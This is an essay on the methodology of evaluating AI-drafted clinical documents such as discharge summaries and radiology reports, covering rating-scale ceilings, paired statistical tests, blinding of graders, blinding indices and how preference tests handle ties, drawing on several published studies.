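Of 1,065 patients who left the hospital during one week in April 2025, 300 had a finished letter from a physician. Mehri and colleagues dropped eight cases, six of them because the software failed to produce a summary, and kept 292. GPT-4o wrote the drafts through a tool built into the hospital's record system, and nobody edited them. Four junior and four senior clinicians graded the texts. Each pair went to two of them, who didn't know which text was the AI's.

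The graders scored each summary for completeness, correctness and conciseness, and answered yes or no to whether they would trust it for routine clinical use. The table shows median scores, with the interquartile range in brackets. The half points come from averaging two graders' scores.

| Measure | AI drafts | Originals | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 (4.0–5.0) | 5.0 (4.5–5.0) | < 0.001 |
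| Correctness | 5.0 (4.5–5.0) | 5.0 (4.6–5.0) | 0.14 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 (4.5–5.0) | 4.5 (4.0–5.0) | < 0.001 |
| Total, 3 to 15 | 14 (13–15) | 14 (13–15) | 0.34 |
| Both graders trusted it | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) | |
| Only one grader trusted it | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) | |
| Neither grader trusted it | 9 (3.1%) | 0 | |

Graders answered "no" to the question about trust 52 times for the drafts and 13 times for the originals, although Mehri and colleagues conclude from the equal totals that the drafts were comparable to the physicians' summaries. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even under the least favourable assumption about how the "no" answers were paired, McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no answers, gives a p-value below 0.001.

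The ceiling explains only part of this. With a median of 14 out of 15, a very good summary had almost no room to score higher than a good one. But the summaries that graders distrusted were presumably near the bottom, where scores had plenty of room to differ. The headline result doesn't show how low they scored, because the median is the same whether a summary below it scores 12 or 3. In neurology, for example, the median for the drafts' correctness was a perfect 5.0, although scores went down to 2.0.

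Adding up the scores for each dimension also hid a difference between the drafts and the originals. The drafts averaged 124 words and the originals 204, so the drafts' higher scores for conciseness offset their lower scores for completeness. Twenty drafts (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness, which few doctors would excuse for the sake of brevity. Ten of these lacked the clinical course (what happened to the patient in hospital), and nine lacked the plan for further treatment.

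Mehri and colleagues suggest that trust may also be lower because graders recognise an AI's style even when nobody has told them who wrote the text. That may explain some of the "no" answers, but it cannot explain the missing treatment plans.

A ten-point scale would have spread out the good summaries, but the total would still have mixed completeness with conciseness. A wider scale also doesn't always stop scores from bunching at the top. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), people rated summaries for repetition on a seven-point scale, and most of the ratings were a 7 because most summaries repeated nothing. The same may be true of correctness in the Dutch study. The graders didn't have the patients' records, so they could take off points only for errors visible in the text, and they would probably have given many tens on a ten-point scale.

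### Fixing the middle of the scale

A researcher can also avoid the ceiling by defining the middle of the scale. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were keeping to their treatment. The AI drafted each report, and a physician checked and approved it before it went to the patient. Three physicians scored 24 drafts from 1 to 10 on 12 questions, with 5 meaning the quality of the reports they normally wrote by hand.

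The drafts averaged 4.86. The best result was 5.25, for describing how well the patient had followed the treatment, and the worst was 4.42, for the recommended interventions. The five questions about medical judgement averaged 4.76. Physicians therefore found the drafts about as good as their own work, and slightly worse where medical judgement came in. An 8 out of 10 in the pemphigus study doesn't show how the AI's work compares with a physician's. The two scores can't be compared, even though both are out of ten, because a 5 is a pass on the first scale and a poor mark on the second.

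A weakness of this method is that the physicians compared each draft with their memory of their own reports, not with a report on the same patient. They also knew that the AI had written the drafts, and each had their own idea of what counted as a 5. Their average scores were 5.31, 4.28 and 5.00. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to the physicians' varying tolerance for AI text, but each physician seems to have graded a different set of eight cases, so harder cases could also explain the differences.

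The scores may have clustered here too, this time in the middle of the scale. The standard deviation of the overall score was only 0.52, so the physicians hardly used most of the ten points. A busy grader who sees nothing striking in a draft can easily give it a 5. The points above 5 are useful only if graders can imagine a report much better than the ones they write.

Zhang and colleagues used t-tests to check whether scores differed from 5. The average score for time saved was 4.79, which was not significantly different from 5 (p = 0.233). With only 24 cases, this result doesn't show whether the drafts were as good as usual or somewhat worse. To support a claim of equality, researchers should state in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the data rule out a difference that large.

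### May such marks be averaged?

Marks on a rating scale are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 but the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. Taking a mean treats them as interval data, in which all steps are equal. Most researchers do this without comment. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how people evaluate computer-generated text, cites a count in which 68 of 85 papers treated ratings this way.

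In an invented example, four drafts from one system score 5, 5, 5 and 1, and four from another score 4, 4, 4 and 4. Both means are 4. But if a 1 stands for an error that could kill a patient, the drop from 2 to 1 should count for far more than one point, and the second system is clearly better. The median favours the system with the dangerous draft, 5 to 4.

Averaging is easier to justify for the pemphigus marks than for most. Under a deduction rule, each point stands for roughly one minor fault, so a step from 10 to 9 means the same as a step from 6 to 5, at least for graders who follow the rule. Averaging is harder to justify on a scale from "poor" to "excellent", where the distance between marks is undefined. It is unjustified on a scale such as PDSQI-9's for accuracy, where one step down is a misplaced statement and another is an invented one.

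To compare drafts with originals on the same patients, researchers mostly choose between two tests. The paired t-test takes the difference d between the two marks for each patient and divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = mean of d / (standard deviation of d / √n)

where n is the number of patients. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops the patients whose two marks are equal, ranks the remaining differences by size, and compares the sum of the ranks in favour of the draft with the sum in favour of the original. Many people recommend it for ordinal data. But it is not free of assumptions about spacing either, because ranking the differences already treats a drop from 5 to 3 as larger than a drop from 2 to 1.

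Dropping the ties matters in this field because two good reports often get the same mark. Pratt's version of the test ranks the ties with the other differences, then leaves them out of the sums. Suppose six patients have differences of 0, 0, 0, +1, +1 and −2. The standard Wilcoxon test ranks only the last three, and the sums are 3 for the draft and 3 for the original. In Pratt's version the three ties take up the lowest ranks, and the sums become 9 and 6. The t statistic is 0.

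Derrick and White, in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, simulated paired answers on a five-point scale to see how often each test detects a real difference. The table shows the results when the two answers were strongly correlated (0.75) and the typical answer differed by one point.

| Pairs | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon | Pratt's version | Unpaired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
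| 10 | 40% | 30% | 42% | 8% |
| 20 | 75% | 71% | 74% | 23% |
| 30 | 91% | 90% | 90% | 43% |

With 30 patients, the number in the pemphigus study, the three paired tests performed almost equally well. Ignoring the pairing was the serious mistake. The t-test also kept false alarms at or below about 5%, even when both sets of answers clustered at the top of the scale. Derrick and White conclude that the paired t-test is acceptable if the five categories are equally spaced, which is the point in dispute. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a less favourable result by Howcroft and Rieser, who found in 2021 that treating ordinal ratings as interval data makes it harder to detect real differences.

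A paired t-test suits marks given under a deduction rule, where the steps have a common meaning and the average loss of points is of interest. A Wilcoxon test suits marks on a scale with uneven or undefined steps, and Pratt's version is preferable if there are many ties and few patients. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* uses ordinal regression, which estimates the distances between marks from the data instead of assuming they are equal.

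With 292 pairs, Mehri and colleagues would probably have reached the same conclusion about the totals with either test. They would have learned more from counting how many drafts and originals received each mark, which requires no assumption about the spacing between marks and would show both the many reports at the top of the scale and the few at the bottom. In the pemphigus study, the t-tests compared only the two evaluations of the drafts, so they could show only whether one evaluation was stricter than the other.

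## Hiding which report the AI wrote

A grader who knows that AI wrote a report may mark it more harshly or more kindly than it deserves, whatever the scale. Blinding means hiding from graders which report the AI wrote. The term comes from clinical trials, where researchers may hide which treatment each patient receives from patients, investigators or the people who assess the results, as *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) explains.

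A "double-blind" drug trial usually hides the treatment from both the patients and the staff who look after them. When specialists grade reports, there is no patient to blind, so a second blinded person could only be someone like the researcher who hands out the reports or the analyst who compares the scores. Yilmaz and colleagues call their assessment "double-blinded" without saying who, apart from the graders, did not know which reports the AI wrote. They may mean that neither of the two dermatologists knew, which is single blinding with two graders.

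Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, describe their trial at Kyoto University Hospital as "open-label, blinded-endpoint". The physicians knew whether they had AI help when writing the documents, but the ophthalmologists who graded the documents did not know which ones were written with that help.

### Making the reports look alike

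Researchers first remove anything that identifies the author, including names and formatting. For *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, Bosbach, Heide and colleagues (2026) had two models and three residents write reports on follow-up scans of patients with melanoma. One model, Claude, used a round bullet symbol, so the researchers replaced it with a hyphen.

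The order of the reports needs shuffling too, because if the AI draft always came first, a grader who recognised it once could identify it in every case. Bosbach and colleagues shuffled the nine reports on each case separately for each grader. Using a single random order for all graders also hides which report the AI wrote, but the same reports then come last for everyone, when graders are tired.

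Matching length and template takes more work. Shemtob and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the clinicians an identically worded brief asking for a paragraph of about 100 words. In Kyoto, the physicians without AI filled in the AI's template, with the instructions to the machine removed. Models do not always keep to such limits. Their vocabulary can also identify them, so Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) added a guide to medical abbreviations to their prompt in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*.

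Graders should not compare an AI report with an original they wrote, because people recognise their own sentences even when the formatting is hidden. Shemtob and colleagues never gave a grader a record if that person had written its notes or summary. This is harder in a small department, where specialists may also recognise a colleague's phrasing.

### What gives a draft away

Removing names would not have hidden which pemphigus reports the AI wrote, because its drafts were twice as long as the clinicians' reports. In the two pairs of reports that Yilmaz and colleagues printed, both AI drafts end with a warning that the prompt asked for, about visit entries that share a date. Both also have entries for major surgery and other illnesses, and the clinicians' texts include neither the warning nor these entries. One draft rules out six steroid complications in the order the prompt lists them,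 from hyperglycemia to avascular necrosis, where the clinician wrote only "Osteopenia (T score -2)".

If the graders saw texts like these, then after one warning they could have identified the author of every later report that carried one. They also judged both reports on each patient, so recognising the draft would have revealed the original. Yilmaz and colleagues do not report checking whether the dermatologists could tell the two apart. The printed examples make it hard to believe that the blinding worked, though it may have.

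The clues that a text is AI-written vary from model to model. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the published abstracts of urology papers with abstracts by three models. GPT-5.5 averaged 65.8 numbers per abstract, about twice as many as the human authors (29.9) or the other two models, and urologists also recognised it most often.

### Length as a clue and as an advantage

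A report's length can affect its score in two ways. It can reveal who wrote the report, which lets the grader's opinion of AI influence the score. It can also change the score directly, because a longer report has room for more facts and takes longer to read. Blinding cannot remove this second effect, which doesn't depend on knowing the author.

Extra content does not always help. Graders in the study by Shemtob and colleagues found that the AI summaries left out important information less often than the clinicians' did. But they judged only 40.5% of the AI summaries to be free of superfluous information, compared with 91.9% of the clinicians'. The pemphigus graders did not score conciseness separately, so extra length probably helped a draft's scores more than it hurt them.

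An experiment could separate the two effects by varying length and author independently. The model and a clinician would each write a 100-word and a 200-word report on the same patient, and graders would score all four and guess the authors. The difference in scores between the same author's long and short reports would measure the direct effect of length. If graders recognised the AI only at its usual length, that would show that length helps them identify it.

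Matching the average length is not enough to hide the author. In the urology study, average lengths did not differ significantly between the sources, but the human abstracts ranged from 135 to 572 words and the AI abstracts from 241 to 377. The three shortest abstracts were all written by humans.

### Asking graders to guess

The direct way to test blinding is to ask graders who they think wrote each report. When Shemtob and colleagues did this, their graders were right 89.8% of the time. Each grader had written ten summaries to the same brief and then read 30 by clinicians and 30 by GPT-4, which probably helped them tell the two apart. The clinicians' summaries scored slightly higher overall (7.39 against 7.00 out of 10), but Shemtob and colleagues acknowledge that recognising the source may have biased graders in the clinicians' favour. The study is therefore best read as an unblinded comparison.

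The Kyoto trial compared three groups of documents. Eight physicians edited AI drafts of a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated eye patients, and nine physicians wrote the same documents without AI. The unedited drafts formed the third group. Five ophthalmologists graded the documents for overall quality from 0 to 10.

| Mean overall mark | Edited drafts | Physicians alone | Unedited drafts |
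|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letters | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The advantage of edited drafts over documents that physicians wrote alone was statistically significant for referral letters (P = .004) but not for discharge summaries (P = .12). The graders also guessed which group each document came from. For discharge summaries, they correctly identified 60.4% of the edited drafts and 75.9% of the documents that physicians wrote alone. For referral letters, they correctly identified 56.3% and 63.0%.

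A grader choosing at random among three groups would be right a third of the time, but real graders may favour one answer. A grader who always answered "physician alone" would be right about all of those documents and wrong about all the others. For any grader who cannot tell the groups apart, the expected rates of correct answers in the three groups add up to 100%. The two rates for discharge summaries already add up to 136%, so the ophthalmologists must have had some clues. The sum for letters is 119%, which is weaker evidence because each group contained only about 50 letters.

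Repeated wording may have been one clue to which summaries the AI wrote. Takayama and colleagues set the model to give the most predictable wording, so the eight unedited drafts for each patient were probably almost identical, and the edited ones probably kept many of the same sentences. The same ophthalmologist read all 25 summaries for a given patient. A grader who recognised the unedited drafts might have marked them down for being AI text. But prejudice against AI can't explain why the edited drafts got the highest marks.

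Hack and colleagues found that readers were much worse at recognizing AI-written abstracts. They took 15 published urology studies and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a new abstract from the paper's text, without the title, authors or journal. They gave the published abstracts the same four headings as the AI versions. Eight urologists, seven of them residents, judged all 60 abstracts.

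The urologists correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They identified 56.8% of the abstracts written by GPT-5.5, 50.9% of Gemini's and 40.0% of Claude's. They agreed with each other on whether an AI or a human wrote an abstract no more than chance would predict, and those who felt confident were no more likely to be right.

Abstracts are short and formal, and the human ones had been through journal editing, whereas visit notes are full of abbreviations, gaps and local habits that a model would have to imitate. The models in the urology study were also newer than the GPT-4 that Shemtob and colleagues used, so either the type of text or the model could explain why the urologists did so much worse than the family doctors. The urologists' failure is therefore not good evidence that dermatologists would fail to recognise a pemphigus draft.

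### A blinding index

The percentage of correct guesses can mislead. The urologists' guesses depended slightly on the true author, even though 49.3% correct looks like chance. They judged 62.4% of the human abstracts to be human-written, but only 50.7% of the AI ones. For Claude's abstracts the share was 60.0%, almost the same as for the human abstracts.

The percentages are also harder to interpret when graders can answer "don't know". Bosbach and colleagues let graders answer "both possible" and counted those answers as misses. They report balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for human and AI texts) of 0.343 for graders from inside their institution and 0.370 for outsiders, which looks worse than chance. The published rates imply that the insiders answered "both possible" 38 times out of 81, were right 26 times and wrong 17 times, so they were correct 60% of the time when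 they chose human or AI. Two-thirds of the texts were by AI, so always answering "AI" would have scored 67%.

A blinding index takes account of both problems. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three of them. The Bang index, which one of them helped to create, is calculated separately for the drafts and the originals:

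index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses

"Don't know" answers count towards the total but not as right or wrong. An index of 1 means every answer was right, −1 means every answer was wrong, and 0 means equal numbers were right and wrong. In this invented example, a grader reads 20 drafts and 20 originals.

| Reports | Guessed "AI" | Guessed "clinician" | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
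| 20 drafts | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12/20 − 4/20 = 0.40 |
| 20 originals | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7/20 − 9/20 = −0.10 |

On its own, 0.40 suggests that the grader recognised many of the drafts. But the grader also took nine of the 20 originals for AI text, so part of that success came from a general tendency to suspect AI. Adding the two indices gives 0.30, on a scale where 0 means that the answers were unrelated to the true author and 2 means perfect recognition.

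The next table applies the formula to published counts. The third row comes from a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either AI or sonographers, the specialists who perform ultrasound scans. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues use this trial as one of their examples.

| Study | Index, AI | Index, human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shemtob and colleagues, summaries of patient records | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.67 |
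| Hack and colleagues, urology abstracts | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| AI against sonographers, initial interpretations | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

A common rule of thumb is that blinding succeeded if the index for each group is between −0.2 and 0.2, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues warn against relying on this rule too much.

The choice of index can also change the result. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 15 guess right, none guess wrong, and 85 say they don't know. The Bang index is 0.15 for each group, which passes. The simple index, which leaves out the "don't know" answers, gives its worst possible value because everyone who guessed was right. Researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as the index.

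The order of the questions also matters. Hack and colleagues asked graders to guess the author before rating quality, so a suspicion about the author could influence the quality score. Bosbach and colleagues asked about the author last, which is better, but after the first report every grader knows the question is coming.

### What an AI label does to a score

Recognising the author matters only if it changes the marks. Researchers can test this by showing different people the same text under different author labels. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 emergency and internal medicine physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but in half of the conditions the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI system.

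The radiologists rated advice 0.53 points lower when it carried the AI label, about half the 1.00 point they took off when the advice was wrong. Among the other physicians, the label's effect was smaller (0.22 points) and could have been due to chance. The label did not significantly change how often either group reached the right diagnosis.

The effect did not appear again in a second experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). All the advice was correct, and the label changed the quality ratings by only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.771). The results do not support the abstract's claim that physicians rated AI advice higher. Attitudes may have changed between the two experiments, or specialists may mark down AI-labelled advice mainly when some of the advice is wrong.

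Outside medicine, the bias against AI looks more consistent. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), raters could not tell human from AI texts without labels, but strongly preferred whichever text had the "Human Generated" label, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found medical advice less reliable and less empathic when they believed an AI had helped write it. The effects were small, and the label did not change how easy they found the advice to understand.

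The label could also raise the AI's scores. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues told their graders which discharge report was which, and they think this may have inflated the scores of the AI-assisted reports, because people can trust automated systems too much. They concede that they could have hidden who wrote each report. An unblinded study could therefore underrate or overrate the AI.

Reviewers' guesses about authorship are weaker evidence of bias than assigned labels. Hack and colleagues cite an essay contest at the journal *Stroke* in which reviewers guessed the author correctly only half the time but showed a strong bias against essays they suspected were by AI. Suspicion may have lowered the marks, but reviewers may also have suspected AI because they already disliked the essay. Only assigning labels at random can distinguish these explanations.

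### How much matching is too much

Matching an AI draft to the clinician's report can remove what makes the draft useful. If Yilmaz and colleagues had cut their drafts to 105 words, the length of the average clinician's report, they would have had about six words for each of the template's 17 items. They could also have deleted the warnings about duplicate entries, but they consider those useful to clinicians. Graders would then have scored different drafts from the ones a hospital would receive if it adopted the system.

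The same can happen to the originals. An investigator wrote the Kyoto templates, and Takayama and colleagues acknowledge that these may not reflect how individual physicians write. The marks for physicians working alone therefore apply to physicians filling in someone else's template.

A document's format can be part of what makes it useful. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, a study of documents written for patients, the AI-assisted versions had a recognisable, structured layout, and the graders knew which group they were reading. Removing the layout would have made blinding easier, but it might also have removed much of the benefit.

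Shemtob and colleagues suggest that future studies use random "style reformatting" so that style no longer reveals the author. A language model doing the rewriting could introduce a wrong date or drop a qualification, so someone would have to check both reports against the source record again. Hack and colleagues instead let each model decide which findings to report, for the sake of realism. They note that having the models rewrite the published abstracts would have isolated writing style more strictly.

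Researchers can reasonably match any feature a hospital could change without losing information, such as bullets, headings and abbreviations, and leave the warnings and extra clinical detail alone. Graders will then sometimes recognise the AI draft, which the guess test will show. For a subset of patients, researchers could add a second version matched strictly for length and content. If the draft does well in its natural form but not in the matched one, its advantage comes from its length, its extra content or the graders' view of AI, and researchers need to find out which before crediting the model with better writing.

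## Asking which report is better

In a preference test, a blinded grader says which of two reports is better instead of scoring each one. The test is quick to run, and its result fits easily into an abstract. Yilmaz and colleagues asked graders to choose for each of 30 patients, and the result was close to a draw. A draw can mean the reports were equally good, the graders could not tell which was better, or there were too few patients to find a difference.

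### What a choice adds and what it leaves out

Asking graders to choose the better of two reports avoids some of the problems with rating scales. Two reports that both score 5 out of 5 may still differ, and a grader comparing them side by side can say which is better. The grader's strictness also matters less, because a harsh grader and a lenient one can give the same two reports very different marks and still prefer the same one.

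But a choice only ranks the reports, and the better one may still be dangerous. Golchini and colleagues had emergency physicians compare one-sentence summaries, and they quote a reviewer who rated a pair as equal because both sentences contained the same error. Both stated that the patient had a clot in one of the large veins that drain the brain. Doctors had suspected one at first, but the final MRI did not show it.

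The chest X-ray study by Tanno and colleagues is an early example of both the method and this gap. They report that only one earlier study had directly tested whether experts preferred AI reports to human ones. In that study, a single radiologist ranked three AI reports and one human report on each case and could not rate any of them as equal. Tanno and colleagues gave each case to two radiologists, who saw the X-ray, the original report and one by their model, Flamingo-CXR. The radiologists could choose either report or say that neither was better.

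Tanno and colleagues say in their abstract that at least one of the two radiologists preferred the AI report in over 60% of cases. According to the results section, this figure also includes cases where the radiologist called the reports equivalent, and one favourable vote out of two is enough for a case to count. If two radiologists judged independently, and each found the AI report at least as good in half of the cases, at least one of them would do so in 75%. Elsewhere, Tanno and colleagues report that clinicians found the AI report equivalent or preferable in 43% of cases for the American data and 60% for the Indian data, which is a fairer summary.

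In the study's correction task, radiologists found at least one clinically significant error in 19.9% of the AI reports. For abnormal American X-rays, the AI reports averaged 0.29 such errors each and the originals 0.10. A hospital could not have learned these error rates from the preference figures alone.

Tanno and colleagues then repeated the preference test with the corrected drafts. At least one radiologist found the AI-based report as good as the original or better in 80% of the Indian cases that had needed a correction, up from 63%. For the American cases, the share rose from 54% to 66%. It may not have risen further partly because some corrections were clumsy. In one kind of edit, a radiologist replaced a whole sentence with the single word "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which made the report more correct but less natural to read, and both qualities affect preferences.

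### Ties and forced choices

Yilmaz and colleagues required a choice for every patient, but Tran and colleagues allowed ties when they tested HistoGPT, the model that writes reports on skin biopsies. They took 100 random cases and paired each original report with one by the model, in shuffled order. Two dermatopathologists who had not helped build the collection looked at the slides and picked the report that described the case better, or answered "no difference" if both were equally accurate.

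The two pathologists found no difference in about 45% of cases and preferred the AI report in about 15%, which leaves about 40% for the original. These figures are probably averages over the two, because they seldom agreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.09 for the five most common diagnoses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be about ties, since one pathologist may count a small difference in wording as no difference while the other picks the slightly better report.

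How ties are counted can completely change a study's result. The table shows three studies that offered a tie option. The last two columns for HistoGPT were calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Study | AI better | Tie | Original better | AI's share without ties | AI better or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, skin biopsies | 15% | 45% | 40% | 27% | 60% |
| Golchini and colleagues, emergency one-liners | 50.5% | 11.1% | 38.4% | 56.8% | 61.6% |
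| Van Veen and colleagues, clinical summaries | 36% | 45% | 19% | 65% | 81% |

In the last column, the AI does about equally well on skin biopsies and in the emergency department. In the column before it, the AI loses nearly three out of four decided cases on skin biopsies but wins more than half in the emergency department. Researchers should therefore publish all three counts, so readers can calculate whichever share they need.

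Forcing graders to choose one report hides ties. If graders who see no difference pick at random, the AI gets half of the ties. HistoGPT would then have won about 37.5% of the comparisons, and readers could not have known from that figure that the pathologists saw no difference in nearly half of the cases. The argument for forcing a choice is that graders can otherwise use the tie to avoid a hard decision, and that even a weak preference shows up in the total over many cases. A sensible compromise is to force the choice and then ask whether the chosen report was much better, slightly better or hardly better.

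The HistoGPT result also depends on the model having been given the correct diagnosis for each case. Tran and colleagues asked it to write the rest of the report, a mode they call "Expert Guidance". They argue that an experienced pathologist often knows the diagnosis at a glance and only wants help with the writing. That is a fair use to test, but it prevents the model from making the worst mistake in a pathology report, a wrong diagnosis. When the best version had to choose among more than 100 skin diseases by itself, it reached a weighted F1 score of 0.48. (F1 combines the share of the model's diagnoses that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The pathologists would probably have preferred the original more often if they had also seen drafts with wrong diagnoses. Supplying the diagnosis may also have produced more ties, since the two reports on a case then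 agreed on the most important point.

### How much 32 out of 60 shows

The pemphigus paper gives no margin of error for its preference result, so the intervals below are calculations from its counts. For a share p out of n independent choices, a common formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For p = 32/60 and n = 60, it gives 41% to 65%. So the result is compatible with graders who would choose the clinician's report in nearly six cases out of ten, and with graders who would choose the AI draft in nearly two out of three.

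Even this interval is too narrow, because the 60 choices concern only 30 patients. At least six choices went the other way in the second evaluation. If exactly six did, the 60 choices carry about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the interval is 38% to 68%. If the two evaluations had agreed on every patient, the second would have added no information, so the sample size would be 30 and the interval 36% to 70%.

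With about 15 reversals, the number unrelated evaluations would produce, the formula again gives 41% to 65%. The interval narrows because one evaluation's choice no longer helps predict the other's. In that case the choices may have little to do with the reports, so the extra precision is of little use.

The move from 43.3% to 63.3% could be chance, depending on how many patients the preferred report changed for between the two evaluations. If it changed for exactly six patients, each time to the AI's report, the exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.03, and the two evaluations probably did differ. If it changed for eight, seven towards the AI and one away from it, p is 0.07. More changes in both directions would weaken the evidence further. Yilmaz and colleagues could settle this by publishing the choices for each patient.

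Random picks could account for many of the reversals. A grader who sees no difference between two reports and picks at random will reverse about half of those picks the next time. If all six reversals arose this way, the grader had no real preference for about 12 of the 30 patients. Two dermatologists with different tastes would also produce reversals, so these don't prove indifference. A tie option would have helped to distinguish indifference from a difference in taste.

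Yilmaz and colleagues also report that preference correlated with the quality scores at 0.70 to 0.81. That is about as high as possible, because the correlation between a variable with only two values and one that follows a bell curve cannot exceed about 0.80. If these are the drafts' own scores, the only ones in the paper, the graders nearly always chose the drafts they had scored highly and rejected those they had scored lower. But the quality of the clinician's report should have affected the choice as well. Either the clinicians' reports were all about equally good, or the graders decided which report they liked and then scored the draft to match.

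### When scores and choices disagree

Scores and choices from the same graders can give different impressions. Golchini and colleagues studied the "one-liner", the opening sentence of an emergency physician's note, which gives the patient's identity, relevant history and reason for the visit. They had GPT-4o write one-liners for patients who had been admitted to the same hospital before. The model picked relevant notes from the last admission and used three similar cases with physician-written one-liners as examples.

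Twenty-one emergency physicians reviewed the sentences, each taking one to ten cases that no one else reviewed. They had the notes from the earlier admission, the patient's age and sex, and the complaint recorded at triage. They saw the AI's sentence and the original physician's side by side, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 5.

| Measure | AI | Physician | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
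| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 | 0.78 (0.50 to 1.06) |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 | 0.43 (0.15 to 0.72) |
| Clinical utility | 3.88 | 3.21 | 0.67 (0.36 to 0.97) |

All three differences clearly favour the AI, while the choices favour it much less clearly. Across 99 cases, reviewers preferred the AI's sentence in 50, the physician's in 38, and neither in 11. Excluding ties, they chose the AI's sentence 56.8% of the time (interval 46.4% to 66.7%), so an even split remains possible.

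This is partly because a choice contains less information than a pair of scores, since a win by three points and a win by half a point both count as one win. A study would need roughly 420 decided cases to have an 80% chance of showing that a true win rate of 56.8% differs from 50%, and this one had 88.

If the gaps between the two sentences' scores followed a bell curve, the published standard error implies that the AI should have won about two-thirds of the cases. It won fewer, which suggests that the AI's average lead came partly from a few cases in which the physician's sentence scored very badly, or that reviewers also considered things the three scores did not cover.

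The reviewers' comments support the second possibility. Those who chose the AI's sentence often gave accuracy as the reason. One wrote that it "actually gets the date right", and another liked that it contained no invented history. Those who chose the physician's sentence tended to mention something that would change what they did next. One reviewer would have seen the patient sooner because the sentence mentioned unstable vital signs. The model could not have included those signs if they were measured on the day, because it worked from the notes of an earlier admission.

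This difference in information also makes the scores unfair to the physicians, who wrote their sentences after meeting the patient, while the reviewers had only the notes the model had used. Anything learned at the bedside could look unsupported and lower the physician's accuracy score, even if the reviewer liked having it. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 of 111 completed reviews because the physician's sentence gave a different complaint from the one supplied to the model, but they still say the effects they measured are probably upper bounds on the AI's true advantage. They also could not measure agreement between reviewers because each case had only one.

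For these reasons, the preference result is probably the better guide. It is consistent with a modest advantage for the AI or no advantage.

### Better for whom

Emergency physicians choosing a sentence for other emergency physicians at least know who the reader is. In other studies, graders asked "which is better?" have to imagine the reader. Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026) asked the question in two ways in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* and got opposite answers.

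One study had ChatGPT simplify ten breast imaging reports in 50 words each. Twenty physicians, half of them breast radiologists, then compared each radiologist's report with the AI's version. They preferred the radiologist's version in 148 of 200 evaluations (74%), but picked the AI's as better for patients in 162 of 200 (81%). So in at least 110 evaluations, a physician preferred the radiologist's version personally but chose the AI's for patients.

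Magni and colleagues also asked 314 patients, who preferred the AI's version in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations. The physicians knew which version was the AI's and the patients did not, which may account for some of the difference between 81% and 63%. All the evaluations concern the same ten pairs, so they show quite precisely what these patients thought of these ten texts, but much less about simplified reports in general.

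The patients could tell which text they understood but could not check its accuracy. The physicians could, and they judged the AI's version potentially misleading in 21 of 200 evaluations (10.5%). A text's intended readers can therefore prefer it even if it misleads some of them.

Clinicians also differ in how much detail they need from a report. A dermatologist seeing a pemphigus patient for the first time might want the AI's 218 words, while one who has treated the patient for ten years might need only the clinician's 105. The two dermatologists who prepared the reference answers for the pemphigus study had long experience managing the disease. If they also graded the reports, they needed a full summary less than most readers would. Researchers could avoid this problem by specifying the reader in the question, for example by asking "Which report would you rather have if you were seeing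 this patient for the first time tomorrow?"

### Would a doctor sign it?

Another way is to ask about each report separately, using a decision doctors already make, such as whether to sign a discharge summary before it leaves the hospital. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which half of the summaries were drafts by GPT-4o mini and half were the clinicians' originals. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries judged whether each was fit to sign, without knowing who had written it. They approved 92% of the AI drafts and 70% of the originals with at most minor changes.

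This result describes each report on its own, whereas a preference only compares one report with another, so the doctors could have approved nearly all the summaries or hardly any. The question also matches how hospitals would use a draft, which a doctor would edit before signing.

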